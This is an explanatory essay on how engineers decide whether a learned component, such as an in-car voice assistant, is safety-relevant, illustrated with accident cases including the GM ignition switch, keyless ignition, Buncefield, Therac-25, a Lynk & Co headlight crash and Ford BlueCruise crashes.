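# Deciding whether a learned component is safety-relevant when its failures are emergent

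## What makes a component safety-relevant, and what is an emergent failure?

Safety engineers work out how a machine could hurt people, then change the machine or the way people use it. A car, an aircraft or a power station contains thousands of components, too many for its makers to give each one the most careful treatment. One of the earliest steps, often taken before the detailed design exists, is therefore to decide which components could contribute to harm. Those components get stricter development, more testing and closer monitoring in service, while the rest get ordinary quality control.

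When engineers developed the usual methods for deciding whether a component is safety-relevant, they had in mind parts whose behaviour somebody had designed, such as valves, relays and, later, hand-written software. Many products now also contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data. A learned component can behave harmfully without breaking, and in ways that nobody planned, so it is hard to decide whether it is safety-relevant.

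### Harm, hazards, faults and failures

ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for electrical and electronic systems, defines harm narrowly as "physical injury or damage to the health of persons", as quoted on a Korean glossary page, *ISO 26262 용어*. Other fields have a broader idea of harm. NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (2022), for example, lists major damage and mission failure alongside severe injury.

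A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. A car travelling unlit at night is in a hazardous state even if it gets home safely. A fault is an abnormal condition inside a part, such as a cracked solder joint in a headlamp circuit. A failure occurs when the part stops doing its job, as when the headlamp goes dark. Many accidents progress from fault to failure to hazard to harm. However, a driver who switches off working headlamps creates the same hazard without any fault or failure. ISO 26262 excludes that case by defining a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour, though it adds in a note that the general meaning is wider.

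Airbags and anti-lock brakes perform safety functions, which are functions intended to prevent or reduce harm. *Functional safety and IEC 61508* (2004), a guide to the general standard from which ISO 26262 descends, uses "safety-related" only for systems that must perform such functions. "Safety-relevant" is used more broadly here, for any component that can contribute to harm, whether or not it was intended to protect people.

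NASA classifies software as safety-critical if it meets any one of five criteria. Four concern software with a recognised safety job: it controls or mitigates a hazard, runs a safety-critical function, limits damage, or detects a dangerous state and corrects it. The other criterion, which NASA lists first, is that the software causes or contributes to a hazardous condition, so software with no protective purpose can also be safety-critical.

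That can happen in several ways. A component may command something dangerous directly, mislead a person who then acts on what it displays, or set off a cascading failure, which ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary of ISO 26262, defines as one in which the failure of one element makes another element fail. For example, an entertainment unit could flood a car's data network and delay a message to the brakes. *Comparison and Examples of Risk-informed Safety Classification in Different Countries* (Helander, 2024) reports a real case from the design of a Finnish nuclear plant. The power supply for normal operation was in the lowest class, for equipment with no safety classification, yet it had high importance in a mathematical model of possible accidents.

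### What depends on the decision

Nuclear regulation clearly illustrates the effects of a safety label. In the United States, equipment counts as "safety-related" if a plant needs it to defend against a defined set of accidents that designers must plan for. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems and Components* (2004) describes the special treatment this equipment must receive, which includes particular examinations and tests, documentation, qualified personnel and independent oversight. The commission explains that regulators often introduced these requirements because neither routine operation nor a test under accident conditions could show that the equipment would work when needed, so they asked for extra care in how people built and maintained it.

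The car industry follows a similar pattern, with integrity levels (ASILs) determining which requirements of ISO 26262 apply. NASA's definition of independent verification and validation requires the reviewing organisation to be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer.

Some of the duties are legal and last as long as the equipment does. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components* offers nuclear operators an alternative scheme with four classes, based on both a component's old label and its actual significance. Operators who adopt it must monitor the significant components, whatever their label, and report any event that prevented one from performing a significant function. Elsewhere, some laws define "safety component" in their own way and attach duties to that definition.

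The four classes also make it possible to count mistakes in both directions. Helander gives the results for three systems at one US plant with several reactors. The analysts used a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that estimates how likely different combinations of failures are to end in a serious accident. A component ranked as highly significant if failures involving it accounted for more than 0.5% of the estimated risk, or if that risk more than doubled when the component was assumed to have failed. Another threshold covered single causes that disable several components at once, and a panel of plant experts made the final decision.

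| System | Labelled safety-related | Of these, low significance | Not labelled safety-related | Of these, high significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual heat removal | 3,082 | 1,405 (46%) | 1,377 | 27 (2%) |
| Main steam | 1,763 | 948 (54%) | 3,088 | 294 (10%) |
| Ventilation | 1,404 | 1,398 (99.6%) | 2,585 | 1 (0.04%) |

By this measure, the traditional label covered far too many components, yet it left out 322 that mattered, nearly all in the main steam system. These figures come from one plant and compare the label with a model, not with accident records. Still, they suggest that a component's official purpose is a rough guide to its effect on risk.

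Wrongly classifying many components as safety-relevant leaves less effort for each one. In 1997 the operator of the South Texas nuclear plant got permission to relax quality assurance for parts of low safety significance, but then found that replacements still had to meet separate rules on earthquakes, environmental conditions and pressure vessels. It obtained a broader exemption in August 2001. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission argued that changing the rules would let regulators and industry concentrate on what matters more for safety.

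If a component is wrongly excluded, the hazard goes unmanaged because nobody sets limits on the component's behaviour, tests it in the dangerous situation or monitors it in service. The error also tends to go unnoticed, since the people who might have spotted it are not collecting the data that would reveal it. Finnish practice treats wrongful exclusion and wrongful inclusion differently. According to Helander, a high risk estimate can move equipment into a stricter class, but a low one does not generally move it out. In the US Code of Federal Regulations, *Safety categorization and special treatments* now includes a category for equipment that a purpose-based label misses, called "Non-Safety-Related but Safety-Significant".

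### Learned components and the voice assistant

A probabilistic risk assessment needs a list of the ways each component can fail and a rough estimate of how often. Engineers have both for a valve, but not for a learned component such as an in-car voice assistant.

One example is an ordinary car in which the driver can speak to an assistant that controls the media player, the cabin lamps and the exterior lights. A learned component turns the driver's speech into one of a fixed set of commands, such as "play", "cabin lamps off" or "headlamps off". The command travels over the car's internal network to a conventional controller, which operates the lamps according to rules that engineers wrote. The driver can also use a switch, and a light sensor turns the headlamps on automatically after dark. The assistant has no connection to the steering or the brakes. Its maker offers it as a convenience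 feature, and it performs no safety function. A voice command was involved in a real car crash in February 2026.

To build the learned component, engineers collect recordings of speech and pair each one with the command the speaker wanted. They choose a mathematical model with a very large number of adjustable values, then run a training program that changes those values until the model's outputs mostly match the examples. No one writes a rule for which sounds mean "headlamps off".

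They use training because they could not write such a rule. No one can list every accent, half-finished sentence and background noise and state the right command for each, so there is no complete specification to check the result against. NASA describes software verification as confirming that a product reflects its requirements, or that "you built it right". With conventional code, a reviewer can look for the lines that carry out a requirement. Here the requirement amounts to "understand the driver", and the only precise version of it is a finite collection of recordings.

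A complete specification would not guarantee safety either. Leveson (2013) argues in *An STPA Primer* that software is much more likely to contribute to accidents through inadequate requirements than through errors in carrying them out. A program can do exactly what its requirements demand, every time, and still be unsafe. But people can at least read a written requirement and object to it, which they cannot do with the few million trained values in a learned component.

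Developers usually have a score on a test set instead, measured on examples they kept out of training. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, criticise treating such scores as the goal when they are only a proxy for certain risks. Suppose the assistant picks the right command 99% of the time. Its score would be the same whether the remaining 1% consisted entirely of wrong songs or included a request for the reading lamp that turns off the headlamps. Rismani and colleagues add that people often recognise the harms of learned systems only after they have occurred, when reducing them is harder and more expensive.

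### Three meanings of "emergent"

Engineers call a failure emergent when harmful behaviour arises from interaction, or from learned behaviour that nobody specified, often without any part being broken. The term covers three situations, each needing a different kind of investigation.

In the oldest sense of the term, an emergent failure arises from interactions between components. Leveson illustrates emergent properties with gridlock, which nobody can predict by examining individual cars because it depends on how the cars and roads relate to one another. She regards safety as an emergent property too, and distinguishes accidents in which components fail from accidents in which working components interact badly. Suppose that a driver waiting in a brightly lit car park asks the assistant to turn off the headlamps. The assistant passes the request to the lamp controller, which treats it as a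 manual override and stops using the light sensor. When the driver then pulls out onto an unlit road, the headlamps stay off, even though every component has worked as designed.

"Emergent" can also describe behaviour that a component learned in training without anyone intending it. Perhaps many of the training recordings came from people parking at home, who said "good night" to a passenger and then switched everything off, so the model learned to associate the phrase with turning off all the lamps. Later, a driver on a motorway ends a phone call with "good night", and the lamps go off. No engineer specified this behaviour or knew about it.

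Finally, a failure may appear only when users, surroundings or software change. Suppose an early version of the car lets the assistant control only the cabin lamps, through a command called "lights off". An update to the lamp controller then extends that command to every lamp on the car. The assistant has not changed since the engineers assessed it, but the same misheard sentence now turns off the headlamps as well as the cabin lamps.

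Change can also come from how a plant is run. Leveson describes how financial pressure at the chemical plant in Bhopal, India, led to less maintenance, less qualified staff and refrigeration being shut down, until none of the safety devices worked when the accident happened. An audit two years earlier had noted many of these problems. The US nuclear rule with four classes guards against this kind of drift by requiring operators to review changes to the plant and its practices at least once every two refuelling outages, and to update the classification where appropriate.

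An analyst could in principle find the car-park problem by reading the specifications of the assistant and the lamp controller side by side. The association with "good night" exists only in the trained values, not in any document, and a test will expose it only if somebody thinks to say the phrase or says it by chance. The update did not exist when the engineers made their decision. A single accident can involve all three.

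We therefore need to ask separately what a component can affect and how it could go wrong. What it can affect is its authority, which covers everything it can command, block or influence, including what people do. Much of the voice assistant's authority can be found by checking its list of commands and its wiring. It can turn off the headlamps, however well or badly it was trained. Its influence on people takes more thought, since a driver may look away from the road to check whether the assistant understood, and loud music may cover a siren.

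Engineers can never complete the list of ways a learned component could go wrong, yet the usual procedures rely on such a list. NASA, for instance, requires the classification of software to be traceable to a hazard analysis, and if the "good night" command is missing from that analysis, nothing can be traced to it. It therefore matters how well engineers can judge safety relevance from a component's authority alone.

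## How have features treated as conveniences contributed to accidents?

A component's authority is easiest to trace after an accident, because investigators then know where to look. In four well-documented cases, people treated a feature as a matter of comfort or routine operation until it contributed to deaths, injuries or a major explosion. None involved a learned component. Engineers had designed every part, so someone could in principle have found the danger beforehand, and in each case a specific fact would have changed the classification.

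### The General Motors ignition switch

In autumn 2002 an engineer at General Motors approved an ignition switch that turned far too easily, and the company fitted it to the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars. A heavy key chain could turn the switch from Run to Accessory while the car was moving. The engine then stalled, and the driver lost power assistance for the steering and brakes.

GM staff classed the switch's defect as a convenience problem, although the switch was not itself a convenience feature. In 2014 the company hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to find out why it had taken so long to recall the cars. His report, as quoted by GM Authority (2014), found that staff saw the stalls as a "customer convenience" issue, annoying but not particularly serious. According to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect*, the Cobalt's quality manager held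 that view even after experiencing a stall in a moving car himself.

This classification shaped GM's response. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) describes a February 2005 notice that asked dealers to suggest removing unnecessary items from key chains. GM did not send the notice to owners. In March, engineers presented two "best solutions", neither of which improved the switch. One of the committees reviewing such proposals had members from across the vehicle's systems so that someone would notice if a problem in one part affected another. In his Senate testimony, *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2014), Valukas explained that the committees debated whether a fix was worth its cost because they did not realise they were dealing with a safety defect.

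GM had designed the airbags not to deploy when the key was in Accessory or Off, so the occupants of a car that stalled and then hit something had no airbag protection. The engineers who investigated the stalls in 2004 and 2005 did not know this, although other people at GM did, according to a passage quoted in The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released*. In early 2007 a Wisconsin state trooper investigating a fatal Cobalt crash noted both the key position and its effect on the airbags, according to the World Socialist Web Site's (2014) summary of the Valukas findings.

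GM took another seven years to act. In 2006 the engineer who had approved the switch authorised a stiffer version without changing the part number, which confused later investigators. They understood what had happened only in 2013, after an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer dismantled switches from different years and compared them. GM began the recall in February 2014. It covered about 2.6 million cars, mostly from model years 2003 to 2007, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM's fatal ignition switch flaws*.

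Estimates of deaths from the switch vary. In June 2014 GM counted at least 13, while lawyers suing the company put the number close to 60. A compensation fund run by the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg later paid for 124 deaths. The counts differ partly because of the standard of proof. Valukas left it to the courts and Feinberg to decide which accidents the switch had caused. The definition of the defect also matters, since a count limited to airbags that failed to deploy would leave out someone who died because the steering became heavy. The campaign group Center for Auto Safety, in *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report*, cited 2,004 death and injury claims that GM had reported for the recalled cars, but these were not confirmed cases.

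The group also disputed that the engineers misclassified the defect because they didn't know how it affected the airbags. Stalling had already led to more than 300 safety recalls, and GM had lost a court case over whether loss of power on the road was a safety defect. In *CAS Letter to GM Investigator Anton Valukas re* (2014), the group accused Valukas of leaving out evidence that senior managers had regarded stalling as a safety defect. The objection is strong because losing power steering and braking assistance in traffic is dangerous whatever the airbags do. The engineers could therefore have classified the defect correctly without knowing about the airbags, although knowing would have made the mistake much harder to defend.

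### Keyless ignition and carbon monoxide

In a car with keyless ignition, the driver carries an electronic fob and starts the engine by pressing a button. The US car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), called these systems "electronic convenience controls" in a proposed rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Theft Protection and Rollaway Prevention* (2011). Eleven manufacturers made about 5,000 cars with keyless ignition as standard or optional equipment in model year 2002, and more than 1.2 million in model year 2008.

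The angle of a metal car key showed whether the engine was on, and drivers of automatics could remove the key only with the transmission in Park. A driver who walked away with the key could therefore be confident that the engine was off. Some drivers assumed the same of the key fob, as Fortune (2018) explained, but the engine of a keyless car can keep running after the fob has left the car. If the car is in an attached garage, carbon monoxide from the exhaust can spread into the house and kill people in their sleep.

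Two complaints to NHTSA show how easily this happened, even when the car worked as designed. The owner of a 2007 Lexus parked in the garage, left the fob in the car and went to bed, then woke at about 2:15 a.m. to a carbon monoxide alarm. The engine had been almost silent. Another family went indoors without switching off their hybrid, which made no noise while running on its battery, and the petrol engine started later.

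Even the safety rules were written for metal keys. NHTSA required a warning sound when a driver opened the door with the key still in the ignition, but exempted cars whose engines were running because it assumed that anyone who left a key in a running car must have meant to. That assumption was no longer valid once an invisible electronic code replaced the metal key.

The button created another problem when drivers needed to stop a moving car. In August 2009, four people died near San Diego in a Lexus whose accelerator pedal had apparently caught on a floor mat. The button stopped the engine immediately if the car was stationary, but the driver had to hold it for up to three seconds if the car was moving, and nothing on the dashboard explained this. NHTSA understood that manufacturers used different timings to keep drivers from switching off the engine by accident.

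Official figures on carbon monoxide poisoning from cars with keyless ignition are sparse. NHTSA found four complaints about such incidents in the ten years before its 2011 proposal, and it had investigated only four fatal incidents by the end of 2016. The New York Times (2019) searched news reports, lawsuits, and police and fire records and found 28 deaths and 45 injuries since 2006. *With New Technology Comes New Ways to Die* (The Truth About Cars, 2019) gave a later count of 37 deaths since 2005. The official numbers are low partly because NHTSA's main databases cover vehicles in traffic, not cars parked in garages. Without a matching count for cars with metal keys, none of these figures shows how much keyless ignition added to the risk.

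In 2011 NHTSA proposed a one-second external warning sound for drivers who walked away from a running car with the fob. It estimated that the whole proposal would cost the industry less than $500,000 a year. The agency also considered requiring the engine to switch off automatically but could not settle on a time limit, because some people leave pets in an air-conditioned car or sleep in one for hours. Manufacturers feared louder warnings would annoy customers, while consumer advocates wanted automatic shut-off, according to *Toyota Has the Most Keyless Ignition Related Deaths, But Takes no Action*, by the consultancy Safety Research & Strategies.

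In 2021, Congress ordered NHTSA to require automatic engine shut-off. The agency missed the two-year deadline and explained in its *Rulemaking Status Report* (2024) that it was still researching how long an engine could safely idle. It planned to issue a new proposal in summer 2025. In November, ten senators complained in a letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2025) that the proposal had still not appeared. Some manufacturers had meanwhile added automatic shut-off voluntarily, but Safety Research & Strategies, in *Congress Forces NHTSA to Address Keyless Safety Hazards*, called its adoption "spotty".

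The original classification omitted the fact that drivers used the metal key to tell whether they had switched off the engine. Replacing the key therefore removed an unrecognized safeguard.

### The Buncefield fuel depot

Tank 912 at the Buncefield depot, north-west of London, could hold six million litres of fuel. An automatic gauge displayed the fuel level in the control room, where supervisors used it to manage deliveries. A separate high-level switch was meant to prevent an overflow by closing the valves and sounding an alarm.

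People treated the gauge as operating equipment with an irritating fault. *Buncefield*, the official account of the accident's causes by Britain's Health and Safety Executive and Environment Agency, reports that the gauge stuck 14 times between 31 August and 11 December 2005. Sometimes supervisors freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle, and sometimes they called in the maintenance contractor, which never properly identified the cause. Staff did not log the fault consistently, so the operations manager did not know how often it occurred.

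At 3:05 a.m. on 11 December, the gauge stuck again while petrol was flowing into the tank. All three of its alarms relied on the same reading, so none sounded. The supervisors usually waited for an alarm before acting, and the display for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of windows on the only screen.

The separate switch did not work either, because its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position and the installers had left the padlock off. They apparently thought it was only there to prevent tampering.

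Petrol began to overflow at 5:37 a.m. More than 250,000 litres escaped, and the vapour formed a cloud about 360 metres across. At 6:01 somebody pressed the fire alarm, which started a water pump that probably sparked the explosion. The fire engulfed more than 20 tanks and burned for five days. Nobody died, probably because it was early on a Sunday, but IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, lists 43 minor injuries and about 2,000 people evacuated. Fuel and firefighting foam polluted the groundwater, and Occupational Health & Safety's *Buncefield Report Faults PSM Failures* (2011) put the damage at more than $1.6 billion.

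The depot had come to depend more heavily on the gauge as its work changed. Fuel throughput had quadrupled since the late 1960s, and much of the increase came after a neighbouring terminal closed in 2002. Two of the three supply pipelines were controlled from outside the depot, and the supervisors could not directly see how fast fuel was arriving through them. Shortly before the explosion, the flow in one rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge. Storage space was so tight that passing warning alarms had become a normal part of filling a tank, with supervisors sometimes letting the level rise past the "high" alarm and occasionally past the "high-high" one.

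The Competent Authority found that the gauge's failings made the depot rely more on the switch, but the switch was often out of action, which made the depot rely more on the gauge. Managers did not examine the two problems together, and nobody had done a risk assessment of the control room. If managers had known that the gauge was sometimes the only working protection against an overflow, they could hardly have treated its 14 failures as a maintenance nuisance. The official investigation board later called for automatic overfill protection fully independent of the gauge, as Process Engineering reported in *Buncefield board demands major safety changes*.

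### The Therac-25 radiation machine

The Therac-25, made by AECL, treated cancer patients with either electrons or X-rays. In two earlier models that AECL had helped build, the computer "merely added convenience" to hardware that could work alone (Leveson and Turner, 1993, *An Investigation of Therac-25 Accidents*). Those models kept their hardware interlocks, simple mechanisms that block dangerous commands from the computer. For the Therac-25, AECL reused some of the old software but left out many of the interlocks and relied on the computer instead.

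Operators complained that typing in a treatment took too long, so before the first machine was installed, AECL let them copy existing values by pressing the return key. Leveson and Turner write in a sidebar, *The Operator Interface*, that this change "was to figure in several accidents". Another shortcut let operators resume after many error messages by pressing the "P" key, up to five times before the machine required a full reset.

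On 21 March 1986 an experienced operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, pressed return several times to keep the other values and started the beam. The software took about eight seconds to set the magnets that steer the beam and checked for corrections only during the first part of that time. Because she finished so quickly, it kept the beam settings for X-rays. Another part of the program had registered the correction and moved the turntable, which places equipment in the beam's path, to the electron position. The screen showed the corrected treatment, and the software apparently had no check for the mismatch.

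The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose far below the prescribed one. The operator was used to harmless stoppages, so she pressed "P", and the machine fired again. Later simulations suggested that the patient had absorbed between 16,500 and 25,000 rads of radiation instead of 180. He died five months later. Another man received an overdose in the same way at the same clinic on 11 April and died three weeks later.

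The error depended on how quickly the operator typed, which made it hard to find. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with her to reproduce it and had to practice before he could type fast enough. AECL's engineers could not reproduce it until he told them that speed mattered. A slow typist might never have triggered the error, so it became more likely as the operator gained experience.

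Faster data entry does not explain all of the Therac-25 accidents. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave massive overdoses to six people, at least three of whom died from related complications. The last accident, in Yakima, Washington, involved a different software error, and Leveson and Turner could not determine which errors caused the first three. They considered the individual bugs less important than the decision to build a machine that relied on software for safety. Leveson adds in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so information about how AECL developed the software is incomplete.

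The older Therac-20 had the same data-entry bug as the Therac-25. At the University of Chicago, its fuses and circuit breakers tripped as often as three times a week when new students were learning the machine. After the Tyler accidents, a physicist at the university traced the problem to certain ways of editing the treatment data. Independent circuits had stopped the beam from turning on, so the bug was only a nuisance.

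AECL's safety analysis of March 1983 should have shown that the hardware no longer protected patients from the software, but it apparently excluded programming errors. It gave the event "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of about four in a billion, without justification. Even after the two overdoses in Tyler, AECL's first letter to users told them to disable the cursor key but did not describe the danger. The US Food and Drug Administration objected that the letter implied the inconvenience of losing the key outweighed the need to disable it.

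### Hidden dependencies, lost cues and growing reliance

In each case, a protection depended on something that the people responsible for it did not connect with safety. Tracing authority, without first listing every possible failure, would have revealed this much more easily in some cases than in others.

The dependency would have been fairly easy to find at GM. An engineer could have checked the design documents for functions that stop working when the key leaves Run and found the airbags among them, without knowing that the switch was weak. Similarly, comparing the Therac-25 with the Therac-20 would have shown that software could now deliver a beam that hardware used to block. At Buncefield the design showed that all three alarms relied on one reading, but an analyst would have had to watch the supervisors at work to learn that they filled tanks by waiting for alarms. Keyless ignition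 is the hardest case because the dependency lay in what drivers believed about a key in their pocket, and somebody had to ask how people knew that the engine was off to find it.

People also lacked reliable cues that something was wrong in the other cases. When the first patient was hurt in Tyler, the operator was outside the treatment room, the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. A therapist at another clinic saw an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, so an error message was poor evidence of danger. At Buncefield, a stuck gauge looked much like a tank that was not being filled. The voice assistant could also remove a cue. A driver who turns a rotary lamp switch can see or feel its position afterwards, but a spoken command leaves no switch position to check.

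Reliance also grew after the original design decisions. Buncefield handled more fuel, Therac operators typed faster, and keyless ignition spread from luxury models to family cars. A classification that was reasonable at first could therefore have become wrong. Calling a feature a convenience also made a wrong classification harder to correct, because GM judged repairs mainly by cost, and Buncefield's managers never saw a full record of the gauge's failures.

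### The conveniences that caused no harm

We know about all four cases because something went badly wrong. Many convenience features have never hurt anyone, and those don't get accident reports. The cases therefore illustrate how a feature can be misclassified, but not how often this happens or whether features called conveniences are more dangerous than others. Finding that out would require a complete list of such features and a count of how many turned out to matter for safety. The figures from the US nuclear plant come closer because they cover whole systems. Just under 5% of the components without a safety label in those systems turned out to matter for safety.

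Knowing the outcome also makes the crucial link look more obvious than it was. Investigators trace one chain of causes back from a crash, but engineers beforehand face thousands of possible connections, most of them harmless. NHTSA acknowledged a related weakness in its evidence on keyless ignition, which was that owners' complaints were not a random sample and nobody had investigated most of the incidents.

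Comparisons within a case are less vulnerable to this problem. The same bug injured patients on the Therac-25 but only blew fuses on the Therac-20, which is good evidence that the interlocks missing from the Therac-25 made the difference. Valukas noted that the Cobalt's accident record differed markedly before and after model year 2008, when the stiffer switch came into use. But neither comparison measures how many false alarms engineers would raise if they looked for hidden dependencies everywhere. In a modern car, almost every component shares a power supply, a data network or the driver's attention with something safety-critical, so a method that flagged every such link would have caught all four cases but also raised false alarms about components such as the radio.

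## What has happened when the convenience feature was learned?

After an accident involving a feature that depends on a learned component, outsiders often have only a video, a log or the maker's own account, and they may not know which parts of the feature were learned. The best-documented cases so far involve voice control and driver assistance in cars. A death at a vegetable-sorting plant is an industrial example.

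### The Lynk & Co headlights

On the night of 25 February 2026, a driver on a Chinese highway used a voice command to turn off the reading lights in a Lynk & Co Z20, a compact electric SUV. The headlights also went out. The driver tried to turn them back on by voice but failed, and the car hit a guardrail. Dashcam video of the crash soon spread online.

According to Gasgoo's *Voice command mistakenly switches off headlights during night driving* (2026), Mu Jun, a deputy general manager in Lynk & Co's sales business, acknowledged the next day on the social network Weibo that a voice command had mistakenly switched off the headlights of a moving Z20. Mu apologised and announced that an over-the-air software update was already available. With the update, drivers can turn off the headlights of a moving car only by hand.

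The rest of the story comes from the driver and the video, and the accounts differ on important details. Global Times' *Lynk & Co moves swiftly to fix voice-controlled lighting issue* (2026) gives the request as "turn off the reading light". The less reliable Internet Info Agency (2026) gives it as "turn off all reading lights", and the word "all" could have changed how the software interpreted the request. According to InsideEVs' *A Software Glitched Turned Off The Lights, Then The Car Crashed*, when the driver tried to restore the lights, the assistant replied that the operation could not be completed. Another Internet Info Agency report says the assistant did not respond at all to repeated attempts to wake it, which would be a different fault. That report mentions no injuries. Ismail's *Driver Crashes After Unintentionally Disabling Headlights With a Voice Command* (2026) says the occupants'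 condition was unclear, but that they seemed to be talking normally just after the crash.

The cause is not public. A learned language model may have turned a request about the reading lights into one about every light on the car. Or it may have interpreted the request correctly and passed it to a fixed table of commands, written by engineers, whose matching entry covered too many lamps. The lamp controller could also have linked the two sets of lights, so that turning off one turned off the other however the request arrived. According to Global Times, the apology concerned the "linkage" of the lighting system, which suggests a fault in the controller, but the company called its remedy an optimisation of voice control, which suggests a fault in the assistant. Zhang Xiang, secretary-general of an association of vehicle engineers, who was commenting from outside the company, told the newspaper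 that the problem lay in voice recognition and control logic. That description could fit almost any of these explanations.

An engineer with an unmodified car could probably have located the fault in an afternoon. If turning off the reading lights on the touchscreen also turned off the headlights, the fault would be in the controller. If this happened only with spoken requests, the engineer could check the assistant's log to see whether the model had produced the right command.

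Owners of other cars tried similar commands after the crash. Ismail, citing the news site CnEVPost, reports that the cars mostly blocked specific requests to turn off the headlights, but that some accepted vaguer requests about any or all lights. According to another Internet Info Agency report, Zeekr models and the Deepal S05 obeyed "turn off all lights" while moving, whereas Tesla and Xiaomi cars required the driver to park first. These trials were informal, with no record of software versions or the number of attempts.

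The trials suggest that engineers at some of these companies had recognised unlit driving as a hazard, since they had blocked the obvious command. But they had apparently blocked particular requests rather than the lamp control itself, so a different request could still turn the lamps off. When an owner said "turn off all lights", the assistant correctly carried out the request, so a more accurate language model would not have removed the hazard.

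Lynk & Co's update reduced what the assistant could control. The update should work whichever explanation of the failure is correct, which may be why the company could release it within a day, but this also means that it provides little evidence about the cause. Before the crash, an analyst who listed what the assistant could control would have found the headlights. The driver's difficulty in turning them back on would have been harder to foresee, because the analyst would also have had to ask whether a driver on a dark road could undo each command as quickly as the car carried it out. Caixin Global's *Smart Car That Mistakenly Turned Off Headlights Sparks Safety Debate* (2026) reports that industry experts called for physical backups for safety-related controls after the crash.

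### Partial automation and crash rates

A spoken command can turn off the headlights instantly, but partial driving automation can also contribute to harm more slowly, by changing what the driver does during a journey. It combines adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a distance from the vehicle ahead, with lane centring, which steers the car along the middle of its lane. The driver must keep watching the road and take over whenever the system cannot handle a situation. Manufacturers commonly use trained models to recognise lanes and vehicles in camera images, although they rarely publish which parts of a system are learned.

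David Harkey, president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, called partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats" (IIHS, 2024).

The announcement presented a study by Cicchino (2024), *Convenience or safety system?*, which compared police-reported crashes per mile in 17 US states between 2013 and 2022. The vehicles were Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMW and Mini models from 2013 to 2017. Some had partial automation, some had only crash avoidance features such as automatic emergency braking, and some had neither. Cicchino adjusted for location, model year, and drivers' age and gender, and counted only the kinds of crash that partial automation might prevent.

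Nissan Rogues with collision warning and automatic braking had 49% fewer rear-end crashes per mile than Rogues without crash avoidance features, and those with partial automation had 62% fewer. Something else about the cars or their owners probably explained the further reduction, because the apparent benefit of partial automation was the same on slow roads, where drivers would seldom use it and lane centring worked only behind another vehicle. Headlights are one possible explanation, since Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have good ones and the gap in crash rates was widest in the dark. In the BMWs, partial automation had no significant effect on crashes in which a car left its lane.

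Cicchino did not know whether drivers had switched the system on before a crash, and newer systems may perform better than those studied. Some evidence also points to safer driving. Cicchino cites research in which drivers using adaptive cruise control kept farther from the vehicle ahead and changed lanes less often. In a study of Cadillac drivers, hard braking was less likely with General Motors' Super Cruise engaged than in manual driving under similar conditions. However, a comparison of GM vehicles with and without Super Cruise found no meaningful difference in crash risk. Tesla has promoted Autopilot as improving safety, but the gap it reported between crash rates with and without Autopilot shrank when a researcher adjusted for the amount of motorway driving.

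At General Motors, the word "convenience" had helped to justify not fixing a dangerous ignition switch, whereas IIHS used it to warn drivers and regulators not to expect protection from partial automation. A convenience feature can cause crashes even if it doesn't prevent any. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) made a similar argument in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), saying that systems that offer convenience without a clear safety benefit need continued assessment, particularly because drivers tend to stop paying attention.

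### Two crashes with Ford BlueCruise

The NTSB investigated two fatal crashes from early 2024 involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving system. In both, a Mustang Mach-E struck stationary vehicles at night at more than 70 mph, and neither the driver nor the car braked or steered beforehand.

In San Antonio, Texas, the Ford hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford's driver had been looking at the central screen for directions to a charging station. A camera on the steering column recorded him looking at the road three times in the last five seconds, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. BlueCruise issued a warning only after a driver had looked away for five seconds without a break, so each glance at the road restarted the five-second count.

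He had received two warnings, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. The NTSB calculated that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. Euro NCAP, the European car-testing programme, expects a monitor to detect ten seconds of accumulated inattention within 30 seconds, and to require a two-second look at the road before resetting the count. A monitor built that way would probably have given him more warnings, though the two he received had not kept his attention on the road.

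In Philadelphia, a driver who had been drinking was travelling at about 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. Her car hit a stopped vehicle and pushed it into another, and the drivers of both vehicles died. According to the gaze data, she was looking towards the windscreen for the final five seconds, but a camera image showed her holding what looked like a phone. Investigators put another driver in the same position in the same type of car and asked him to look at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. The monitor consistently classified his gaze as directed at the windscreen. It measured where the driver's eyes pointed, which was only a proxy for attention to the road.

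The cars failed to brake partly because Ford had deliberately programmed the cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles at high speed. It did this because at long range the sensors could confuse a sign or an overpass with a stopped car, and braking for no reason is also dangerous. The NTSB gives the threshold as 65 mph, while NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) gives it as 62 mph. The owner's manual did not mention this limit. Automatic emergency braking could operate at higher speeds but needed a confident detection from the combined radar and camera data. In Philadelphia the sensors detected the stopped car only 0.4 seconds before impact, with too little confidence to trigger the brakes.

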